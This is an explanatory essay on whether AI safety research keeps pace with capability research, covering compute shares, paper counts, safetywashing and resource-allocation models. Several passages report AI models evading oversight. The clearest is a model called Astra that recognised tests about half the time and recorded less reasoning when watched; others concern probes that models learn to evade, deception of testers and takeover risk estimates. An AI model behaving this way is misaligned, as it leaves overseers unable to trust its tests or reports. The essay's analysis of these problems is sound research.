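# What determines whether AI safety research keeps pace with AI capability research

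## What it means for safety research to keep pace

Capability research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do more, or work faster or more cheaply, while safety research tries to make them less likely to cause serious harm. Much of both happens at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People who ask whether safety research is keeping pace worry that a model may become able to do something dangerous before anyone knows how to make it reliably refrain. It is hard to say whether safety research is keeping pace, partly because people mean different things by the phrase.

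A developer does capability research when it trains its next model with far more compute, the computing capacity used to train, study and run AI models. It also does so when its engineers find a more efficient algorithm that produces a stronger model on the same machines. A November 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, treats these as separate routes and notes that algorithms would keep improving even if data centre construction stopped. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds training data and "scaffolding", the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks.

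Some safety researchers build probes, small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of trouble such as deception. Others filter dangerous material out of the training data so that users cannot easily recover that knowledge from the model later. Both approaches came up at a July 2026 meeting of nearly 200 people, which the research organisation FAR.AI describes in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

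Some work is both safety research and capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, is a method for getting models to do what people want. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, was one of its inventors. Rob Wiblin, introducing Christiano's lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), calls it a key technique that made ChatGPT possible. Some organisations try to avoid work that overlaps in this way. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects* page rules out research that improves safety only by improving a model's general capabilities. People disagree about how far safety and capability research can be kept separate. The definitions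 above classify work by its purpose, which may differ from its effects.

### Inputs, results and sufficiency

In the simplest sense, safety research keeps pace if its inputs (money, people and compute) grow as fast as those of capability research. The usual measure is the safety share, the fraction of a stated total, such as a research budget or payroll, that goes to safety. Keeping pace in this sense requires only that the share stay constant, so a developer that holds it at 1 percent for ten years has kept pace just as much as one that holds it at 50 percent.

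In a stricter sense, keeping pace means that safety findings arrive as fast as capability gains, which is hard to measure. On the forum LessWrong, frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, separates "number-go-up tasks", whose output anyone can score, from the rest. Some safety work can be scored this way, such as making a model resist "jailbreaks", prompts that trick it past its own rules. There is no such score for whether a safety technique will keep working in a smarter model. This matters because developers are handing scorable tasks to AI systems, and they are concentrating on capability tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes a similar argument that if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour, researchers will struggle to tell whether safety is improving, and therefore to speed it up. Both are arguments about what is likely, and neither measures a difference in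 speed. The tools for measuring such a difference are also in doubt. FAR.AI's account of the Seoul meeting lists probes that models learn to evade, tests run with a fraction of the compute that models get in real use, and benchmarks whose expert graders the models have already overtaken. A count of published safety results may therefore include many that no longer hold.

The meaning that matters most for avoiding harm is sufficiency, which means that people know enough to handle a given capability safely when it arrives. Safety research can grow as fast as capability research and still miss this deadline. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the pace of AI development, treats safety research as a stock of knowledge about how to align models with what their developers intend, see inside them and test them. Whatever researchers learn now continues to protect later,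 stronger models. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of research provides. Without that measurement, no budget figure can show that safety knowledge is sufficient.

Safety research can keep pace in one sense but not in another. For example, a hypothetical company spends $90 million on capability research and $10 million on safety research in its first year, and doubles both every year.

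| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research, in the year | 90 | 180 | 360 | 720 |
| Safety research, in the year | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Capability research, running total | 90 | 270 | 630 | 1,350 |
| Safety research, running total | 10 | 30 | 70 | 150 |

The safety share of the research budget stays at 10 percent throughout, so inputs keep pace. If every $10 million of safety money yields one solid finding, findings also double each year, and results keep pace with spending. Suppose that a model able to break into well-defended computer networks becomes possible after $600 million of capability research, and that reliably preventing it from doing so unasked takes $100 million of safety research. If spending is spread evenly over each year, the dangerous model arrives eleven months into year 3, when the company has spent about $67 million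 on safety. Safety spending reaches $100 million four and a half months into year 4. For five and a half months, the company has a model it cannot control, and it could not have predicted this from safety's share of the budget or the number of findings per dollar.

Safety research can also keep pace while its share of spending falls. If the safeguard costs only $25 million and the company freezes safety spending at $10 million a year, the safety share drops below 3 percent by year 3. The safeguard is still ready halfway through that year, five months before anyone needs it.

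The amount of research needed to produce a safeguard is not fixed, and it may be changing. In the model behind *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), capability research speeds up as models improve, because AI helps with AI research. If safety research gets less of that help, a constant share of resources will leave it further and further behind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also reports a more hopeful view from Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier developer Anthropic. He thinks safety researchers can get much more done with current models than they could with earlier ones. Which effect is stronger is an open empirical question.

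In at least one recent case, it looks doubtful that safety research was sufficient. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) describes the testing of Astra, an OpenAI model with strong hacking skills. OpenAI put resources into safety by pausing its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. But Astra could tell that it was being tested about half the time, which makes good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By Rodriguez's account, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The knowledge needed to settle the question was therefore missing at release, though this does not prove that Astra is unsafe.

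### What could widen or narrow the gap

Four factors recur in arguments about the gap, and each can work in either direction.

- **Funding** narrows the gap when it pays for useful safety work that nobody would otherwise do, and widens it when investors pour money into capability faster than anyone adds it to safety.
- **Talent** narrows the gap when able people can train for safety research and make a career of it, and widens it when pay and prestige draw the same people to capability teams.
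- **Incentives** narrow the gap when a developer gains customers or avoids penalties by being safer, and widen it when caution mainly helps its rivals.
- **Institutional structure**, meaning who employs safety researchers and who must act on their findings, narrows the gap when a bad result can stop a release, and widens it when the people who decide on the release are free to ignore the result.

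These incentives involve what economists call externalities, the harms or benefits of a decision that fall on people other than the one who decides. A factory that pollutes a river harms the towns downstream, but its owner has little reason to consider that harm because he doesn't pay for it. Similarly, a developer that releases a dangerous model keeps the revenue while other people bear most of the risk. According to Rodriguez, when a developer holds back instead, the added safety benefits everyone, but every week of waiting lets competitors win customers, investors and researchers.

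In *Existential Risks*, a survey of threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) called reducing such threats a global public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. If that holds for AI safety, safety research would fall behind capability research even among well-meaning companies.

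### Protective technology first

The same paper introduced the term "differential technological development" for the idea that protection should come before danger. Bostrom began from the premise that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development. Bans get broken, which may be tolerable for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach might be fatal for a technology that could end civilisation. People can still influence how fast various technologies develop and, to some extent, in which order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons.

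In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence, an AI far beyond human intellect, among the technologies "especially worth promoting", because it would help against other dangers such as hostile nanotechnology. He acknowledged that superintelligence was itself dangerous, but thought humanity would have to face those dangers at some point anyway. So the principle does not by itself favour slower AI, because its implications depend on which technology one considers the threat and which the protection.

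Luke Muehlhauser applied the idea to AI itself in *AI: The Problem with Solutions*. He called for "differential intellectual progress", in which work on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of AI safety outpaces work on capability, so that the first superhuman AI is safe. In the terms used above, he was asking for sufficiency by a deadline.

The idea of differential technology development circulated for years mostly within a small community, according to *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, a forum post by the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors. They wrote their paper, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), to bring the idea to a wider research and policy audience. The paper uses the model of low-emission energy, a substitute that governments brought forward to lower the risk from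 fossil fuels. The approach depends on being able to predict what a technology will do and change when it arrives, and the paper finds that both are "sometimes viable". Its claims became more modest over time. The original 2022 abstract proposed a "responsible innovation principle", while the revised abstract offers one lens among several. The peer-reviewed version has a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

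*Differential Technology Development* distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, defensive technologies reduce its harm without changing it, and substitutes deliver the same benefit with less risk. AI alignment, the attempt to give a system motives that keep it well behaved, is a safety technology. According to the paper, safety technologies often achieve little if engineers add them late.

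He also sees an advantage in speeding up protective work over banning dangerous work, because a ban fails if one actor breaks it, while a protective project needs only one willing funder. But several of his conditions for success fit AI badly. The approach works best when a safeguard acts directly on the problem, when people can agree on how to judge its effects, and when the threat is not a general-purpose technology whose uses nobody can predict. Current AI is about as general-purpose as any technology, and the Seoul meeting showed how unsettled its safety measurements are. The principle gives a sound reason to want safety research to lead, but much less assurance that extra effort will make it lead.

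### Learning from older technologies

Advanced AI has a short record, so people who argue about it borrow evidence from nuclear power, aviation, medicine and other risky fields. Resemblance alone is weak evidence. A comparison can support a claim about AI if the writer identifies a mechanism, shows that it operated in the older case, and explains how AI differs.

Sandberg mentions the permissive action links that the United States began to fit to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, which are locks that block use without a code. The armed forces resented the locks, adoption lagged for many years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. The case seems to support the idea that people who must operate a safeguard they find a nuisance will undermine it, even after their superiors order it. For AI, this suggests that the announcement of a safeguard is weak evidence that it works.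 The problem could be worse in AI because the weapons belonged to a state with a single chain of command, which could eventually insist on the locks, while competing AI companies have no shared chain of command.

The third step can also rule out the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings, which advocates of a crash programme for safety might cite. Sandberg considers them bad examples because an arms race drove both and each took a noticeable part of a superpower's budget, though both probably sped up their technologies by a decade or more.

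Speed is one difference that affects nearly every comparison between AI and earlier technologies. Cars spread slowly enough for people to see the injuries and invent protection against them. Christiano expects much faster capability gains within a year or two, as AI takes over AI research, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cautions that human institutions may not speed up along with it. Bostrom objects to relying on trial and error because people learned to manage familiar hazards by suffering them repeatedly, whereas some disasters would leave no survivors to learn from them.

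Another difference is that private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that developers still do much of the safety testing internally, even as some of them call for independent assessment. Outsiders often cannot see the evidence that an accident investigator in an older industry would demand.

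Finally, experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Physicists could foresee that a nuclear bomb would be more powerful than any conventional one because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, but no comparable fact settles the argument over AI. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 percent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. A worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes a 75 percent chance of losing control during full-speed development. Sceptics who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly reject the premise of both figures. A safety rule that was accepted elsewhere because everyone feared the same hazard may therefore not transfer to AI.

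*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that draws on environmental and safety cases, suggests considering separately whether people knew enough about a risk and whether they had the power to control it. The lesson for AI differs depending on whether regulators understood the danger but lacked authority, or had authority but didn't know what to look for.

Memory also distorts which cases people choose. Fronteras Desk's *ASU Experts Weigh The Risks Of Innovation* cites a 1972 paper by the economist Anthony Downs, who described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public concern fades once a crisis has passed. Explosions and poisonings lead to inquiries, films and new laws, while averted dangers leave very little to remember. In 1995 governments agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, but anyone who draws only on famous disasters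 will tend to conclude that reform always comes after people have died. The laser ban may still be a weak guide to AI. Sandberg observes that bans hold more easily when few people want the technology, and interest in blinding lasers appears to have been low, whereas demand for AI is immense.

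## Measuring the gap in money, people, compute and papers

Anyone calculating safety's share of money, people, compute or papers has to decide what counts as safety research, what total to divide by and what period to cover, and then say what the result leaves out. Most disagreements about the size of the gap come from these choices.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of how a frontier developer might report its compute. The company uses 64 percent for capability research, 4 percent for other research, which includes safety, and 4 percent for safeguard classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model. Most of the rest serves customers. If all the "other research" is safety research, these figures yield four different safety shares.

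| What counts as safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | Research compute | 6% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers | Research compute and classifiers | 11% |

The company could advertise 11 percent while a critic accused it of 4 percent, and both would have their sums right.

Safety's measured share of compute depends on the period chosen, because compute use is uneven. The share will be much lower in a week when a company trains its next big model than in the week after. Staff are hard to count for a different reason, which is that many researchers split their time between safety and other work. The fair unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the work of one person employed full time, but job titles don't show how people divide their time.

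### Two ratios, 75-fold apart

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, committed $351 million in 2025 to reducing risks from AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had combined capital spending of roughly $410 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware, much of it on data centres and chips. Their capital spending was about 1,170 times Coefficient Giving's commitment.

A second ratio comes from figures Anthropic published on its own research in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) went to safety work, as Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* The ratio of safety compute to other AI R&D compute was about 1 to 16.

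The first ratio looks about 75 times worse than the second, mostly because it uses a much bigger total. Capital spending by the four technology firms is a poor stand-in for capability research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents computers to other firms. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

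Comparing the same $351 million with a total closer to frontier development shrinks the gap by a factor of nearly 18. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, a figure Epoch AI takes from press reports. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure that year, according to The Indian Express. The ratio of the $351 million to those two bills combined is about 1 to 66, and both bills still include the cost of serving customers.

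The remaining factor of about four has several causes. The $351 million covers only one donor's grants, which may pay for policy work and training as well as research. It leaves out safety spending by governments, other donors and the developers themselves. Anthropic's figure covers only its own safety work. The two ratios also use different units, dollars over a year and computing over a week.

The 1 to 1,170 ratio is useful to a philanthropist who wants to know how her money compares with the commercial build-out. If Coefficient Giving doubled its commitment, the ratio would still be about 1 to 580, so she shouldn't expect grants to match that spending. The ratio doesn't show that the industry spends a thousand times more on capability than on safety, because it leaves out the industry's own safety spending. The 1 to 16 ratio is useful to someone who wants to know how one developer divides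 the resources it controls. It is weak evidence about other developers, some of which may do far less safety work.

### What Anthropic's percentages cover

Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) as examples of Anthropic's safety work. These examples don't establish exactly which work counts as safety. An evaluation of whether a model can help build a weapon is plainly safety work, but one that checks whether a model follows instructions reliably might serve safety, the product or both.

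Anthropic also reported a figure of 12 percent, but this is a share of a different total. Infobae explains it as safety's share of the R&D compute directed by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. If agents directed a quarter of all R&D compute and 12 percent of that went to safety, safety would need only 4 percent of the remaining compute to reach 6 percent overall. Agents could not direct much more than half of the compute, because 12 percent of half is already 6 percent of the total.

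So safety got a larger share of the agents' work than of R&D as a whole. Infobae notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models, which may explain the difference. If big training runs use enormous amounts of compute with little direction from agents, they would lower safety's share of all R&D without changing its share of the agents' work. The difference may therefore not ease the worry that developers hand capability tasks to AI first.

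When people repeat a percentage, they can easily lose track of the total it was measured against. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's computing resources went toward safety monitoring. This combines two separate shares into a range and describes them as shares of all compute instead of R&D compute. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company, research uses about two-thirds of the machines, so 6 percent of research compute is 4 percent of the total.

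Anthropic calls both figures conservative and concedes that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, since some safety research depends more on human expertise, as Business Today reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A team of ten people might use hardly any compute while spending months working out how a model could deceive its testers. The figures also cover only one week, so they show no trend, which is a bigger limitation for judging pace. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, according to Mint, and a second measurement made the same way would be more useful than a finer breakdown of the first.

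Data on spending are even scarcer. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus for a public share sale, which Reuters reviewed, gives no figure for safety research. The draft states that the returns on safety spending are unclear and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

It is still possible to put a rough ceiling on Anthropic's spending on safety compute. The prospectus it made public in October 2026 puts compute and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. If all of that had gone on R&D and July's 6 percent had applied throughout, safety's share would have been about $540 million. The real compute figure is probably well below that, because serving customers accounts for a good part of the costs. Salaries would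 be extra. Even half of the $540 million would exceed three-quarters of what Coefficient Giving committed in a year, and it would be one developer's spending on safety compute over six months. This estimate is guesswork based on one week, but it shows how much spending a count of grants can miss.

### Counting papers

Outsiders can count a company's publications without its permission, so several people have tried. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog dating back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's dating back to 2021, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from an index that begins in 2023. He used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then sorted the titles into safety and non-safety and fitted a curve to the safety share of each company's publications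 over time.

The safety share rose at OpenAI and seemed to rise slightly at DeepMind. It fell steadily at Anthropic, which has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three. Finke suggested that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic by their recent output alone might rank them equally.

He described his measure as accurate but doubted how well it reflected what he wanted to know. His method gives a blog post on a company's front page the same weight as an entry in an index of papers. The uncertainty ranges for the companies overlapped or nearly did. He also wondered whether Anthropic's safety work had held steady while its product teams published more.

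One reader pointed out that Finke's program had not searched the separate alignment website where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. That omission alone is reason enough not to rely on the apparent decline in Anthropic's safety share. Another reader noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of general science, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show how it treats its frontier models. The same reader argued that developers seldom publish research that makes those models more capable, but publish safety research more readily. If so, counting only published work overstates the safety share at every company, by a different amount at each.

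Secrecy may also explain a result in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 20 percent of corporate papers (255 of 1,272) and 14 percent of academic ones (438 of 3,140). Companies may care more about safety than universities do, or they may publish less of their capability research because they have much more reason to keep it secret. A count of papers can't separate the two explanations.

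In the largest recent count, *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Their share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 to 4 percent. The total number of accepted papers roughly tripled over the six years while the number of safety papers multiplied by 38, so by this measure safety research more than kept pace.

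Silva and Oduro used language models to classify papers by their titles and abstracts. The first pass used broad criteria to find safety and ethics papers, and the second removed those that mentioned the subject only in passing. To test the labels, they had a model from another company classify a sample. The two sets of labels matched closely on which papers to keep in the first pass, but less closely on how central safety or ethics was to a paper. A human reviewer checked 34 of the disagreements about centrality and agreed with the original model's label in 29. Classification errors of that size could shift the 6.4 percent somewhat, but they could hardly produce a thirteenfold rise in the share.

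The mix of papers is less encouraging than the total. Seventy-two percent of the safety papers were about interpretability, training models to behave as intended, or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 28 papers in six years dealt mainly with scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk or "control" (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to). The count may miss some work on these topics, since a good deal of it appears in company reports and blog posts instead of at these conferences. Even so, the 6.4 percent figure should not reassure a funder who is worried about a model that deceives its makers.

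That share also depends on a narrow definition. Silva and Oduro counted work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and put general reliability in a separate class. They put discrimination and privacy under ethics, as developers do in their own safety policies, but they object to that definition because it treats racial harm as bias and reserves "safety" for catastrophes. None of the 2,182 papers they classed as safety named Black communities in its abstract. Counting ethics papers as safety would nearly double the 2025 share, to about 12 percent.

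A percentage can't measure the gap if its total leaves out capability research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that 2,874 of 6,442 safety and ethics papers, or 45 percent, were purely about safety. It selected the papers using lists of keywords and a language model. The figure therefore compares those two fields only with each other.

### Relabelled work and hidden work

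All of these counts can be wrong if "safety" work mainly makes models more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was happening with benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers report progress. They gathered dozens of language models' scores on common capability tests and used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine them into one general capability score per model. Then they checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with general capability.

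Scores on many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, rose closely with general capability. A developer could improve its result on such a benchmark by training a larger model, without doing any safety research, and then announce the improvement as safety progress. The paper called this "safetywashing". Other benchmarks showed different patterns. For example, more capable models looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. The paper recommended that safety researchers aim at properties that do not improve on their own as models get stronger.

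A property can still matter for safety even if it improves with capability, and people who get fewer falsehoods from a model are better off whatever the cause. The correlation shows only that a higher score is poor evidence of extra safety effort. The exact correlations also belong to the models and benchmarks of 2024, and someone would need to rerun the analysis before applying them to current ones. The underlying problem probably remains, since Silva and Oduro found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics. Their separate class for general reliability keeps some borderline work out of the safety total, but it doesn't show whether a paper's metric simply tracks capability.

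Critics who think the counts overstate safety work also object to including product work. Customers want a chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't embarrass them, so a company would do much of this work anyway, and it can report the cost as alignment spending. Companies have more reason to do this when the figure has consequences. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that could support limits on capability compute. They assume that companies may reframe their activities to escape the label, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. One of Finke's readers went much further and claimed that no developer was doing safety work that could prevent a catastrophe, which would make the true share zero regardless of what companies publish.

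The opposite complaint is that the counts miss safety work by people outside safety teams. An engineer who stops a coding agent from deleting files it was never asked to touch has made the system safer, but her hours and compute will probably be counted as product development. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That makes sense for limiting capability research, which needs many chips, but it would be a mistake in measuring safety effort, where work that uses little compute and is done by a few good people may matter most.

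Both complaints can be true of the same company, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. A developer could reduce the confusion by publishing both a narrow figure, for work it would drop if it cared only about its product, and a broad one, for all work with a plausible safety benefit. Outsiders would still have to trust how the company sorted its work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that third-party auditors check such reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the machines they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no machines they can't see.

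Auditors can hold a company to the definition of safety it used last time, even though they can't settle what ought to count as safety. This consistency is useful because a measure that misses a third of safety work will still show whether safety's share is rising or falling, as long as it misses the same third every year.

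## When more resources produce more safety

Extra money or compute makes AI safer only if researchers can turn it into useful knowledge before dangerous models arrive. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a frontier developer as AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. At what Gan calls full speed, the developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers, and the transition takes 18 months.

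Capability advances in proportion to the square root of the compute devoted to it, so a developer that halves that compute keeps about 71 percent of its pace. Stronger models also do research faster, becoming ten times faster between the start and the endpoint, and the developer's total compute doubles every six months. A developer that slows down therefore has more compute when it reaches the later stages than it otherwise would. As a result, halving the share of compute devoted to capability delays the endpoint by only 4.1 months.

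In the model, the risk of humans permanently losing control over AI has two parts. Monthly risk builds up for as long as an AI system of a given strength is in use, because each month brings more chances for something to go wrong. Step risk comes from training a stronger system, however long the developer takes to do it. Slower research therefore increases only monthly risk.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that shrinks both. At any moment the danger is:

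(monthly risk + step risk × pace of capability) × e^(−S)

Each time safety knowledge, S, rises by about 0.7, all later danger halves. In the main version of the model, this knowledge never goes out of date. Half of the full-speed learning rate needs no dedicated compute, since staff can study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute.

### Moving five points of compute

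Suppose the developer moves 5 percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety research and keeps the share for customers the same. Capability research's share drops from 50 to 45 percent. Its pace initially falls by about 5 percent, because the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95. With compute still growing, the endpoint moves back from month 18 to about month 18.6.

Safety's share of compute doubles, from 5 to 10 percent, but safety learning speeds up by only about a fifth. This is because half of that learning needs no compute and continues at the same rate, while the other half speeds up by 41 percent. But the gain accumulates, and by the endpoint safety knowledge has cut the danger to about a seventh of what it would have been without it, compared with about a fifth at full speed.

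The table adds a case in which customers give up the 5 points instead. The full-speed row is Gan's baseline, and the other two rows are calculated with the same equations.

| Capability | Safety | Customers | Endpoint | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 45% | Month 18 | 75% |
| 45% | 10% | 45% | Month 18.6 | about 63% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | Month 18 | about 65% |

Most of the reduction comes from the extra safety work. The delay contributes less than two points.

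Gan's main result uses a different plan, which takes all the extra safety compute from customers and leaves capability research its full half. Safety starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to the endpoint. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received before the endpoint, about two months' worth. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent or, with a lower starting figure, from 25 to 14 percent. With a constant safety share of about 15 percent, customers would lose the same amount, but the chance would fall only from 75 to 58 percent. Giving safety more compute early works better because early safety work protects more of what follows and customers miss the compute less while models are weak.

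These percentages are inputs and outputs of a scenario in a single-author preprint, not estimates of the real danger. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and the 25 percent is a lower alternative. Gan also assumed how useful safety research is, setting it so that a year's pause at the start would cut the 75 percent to 40 percent, which is one reading of another judgement in the same example. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumed, slowing capability research would add more danger through longer exposure than it removed by giving researchers time. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends at the endpoint. In a variant where it continues, one constant rule with the same cost to customers still leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

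The model is more useful for showing what an argument about resources depends on, such as the argument over who should give up compute for safety research. If customers could use all the capability compute that is freed at the endpoint, they lose a lot from delay, and at small budgets it is better to take the safety compute from them now. If they couldn't, some should come from capability research as well. The answer also depends on how much compute capability research already gets, because a large programme loses less time for each percentage point of compute it gives up. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers received at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. That would favour taking safety compute from capability research, although the remaining 73 percent overstates the research share because it includes free users and internal use.

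### Why a third?

The best-known proposal for a fixed share predates this model. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use, which they described as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". One-third is comparable only if a good part of the budget goes to neither safety nor capabilities. If a company does only safety and capability research, spending a third on safety leaves twice as much for capability.

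Bengio and colleagues gave no calculation for the one-third figure. They argued that humanity was putting vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe, and they cited an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Their list of research needs ranged from interpretability and dangerous-capability tests to reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled attacks. A company could get much closer to a third by counting all of this work as safety research than by using a narrow definition.

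One way to justify giving safety a particular share of compute would be to show the effects of that share. In Gan's model, a developer that keeps capability at 50 percent of compute would have to give safety 25 percent for safety to reach a third of all research compute. Customers would be left with 25 percent and lose about a quarter of their services before the endpoint, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 46 percent. But which share looks best depends on how productive the model assumes safety research to be.

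A weaker justification is that a developer may do well to commit to some share before anyone knows how productive safety research is. Gan tested constant rules against 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten where safety work did not also advance capability, the chosen rule came within 0.28 percentage points of the best constant rule on the same list. This is evidence for committing early, but not for choosing a third in particular. The comparison also excludes rules that change over time, which did better.

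Fixed shares are useful in practice because outsiders can notice when a company misses one. But a manager can meet the target by relabelling product work or funding weak projects. The one-third figure makes most sense as a demand that safety become a major part of AI research. It is not a calculated optimum, and a funder shouldn't treat a company at 30 percent as nearly safe.

### Work that money cannot hurry

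Some safety research has to be done one step at a time. Suppose a failure appears only after an AI agent has worked for five days, and researchers need ten rounds of testing, each based on the results of the one before. The work would take at least 50 days. A funder could pay for a hundred teams to test different ideas at once, but each team would still need five days per round. If a test took 30 minutes, ten rounds would take five hours of testing.

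The order matters even more if developers use each AI system to help check the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which researchers first establish that one generation of agents is not secretly pursuing its own goals, then use those agents to gather evidence about a stronger generation, and so on. An early mistake undermines every later step that depends on it, so a developer gains little by paying for the later steps before the earlier ones are sound.

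The same researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain why safety work is hard to judge. Capability researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would misbehave if it had the chance to do serious harm, but they can't safely give it that chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models, and decide how much they can infer from each result about how the powerful model would behave.

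More spending can add to this evidence without making the conclusion much more reliable. Suppose ten tests each have a one in ten chance of missing a deceptive model. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if the tests fail independently, but still one in ten if they all miss the same models. Most real cases lie in between, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers may not know where. They expect the problem to grow if AI agents produce much of the research, because agents with the same training make related mistakes and reviewers have far more material to compare.

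Scientists in other fields also make mistakes of judgement, but new experiments usually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, and later abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. With AI, such a correction could come too late if a developer has already released a dangerous model because of a mistaken safety assessment.

A funder can look for signs that money is producing results but not safety. One sign is a technique that improves the score it was designed to improve but fails on a test its inventors never saw. Another is a safety assessment that cites dozens of experiments without addressing whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

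### The dispute over human feedback

Safety research can also speed up capability research. The most debated example is RLHF, a method of training models on human preferences. Christiano defended his work on it in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

He argued that researchers needed to get a basic method working before they could make progress on harder problems. RLHF let them build and study systems with realistic faults, and several more ambitious plans for supervising AI needed the same technical parts. He also thought other people would have developed RLHF anyway, since it was increasingly useful. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

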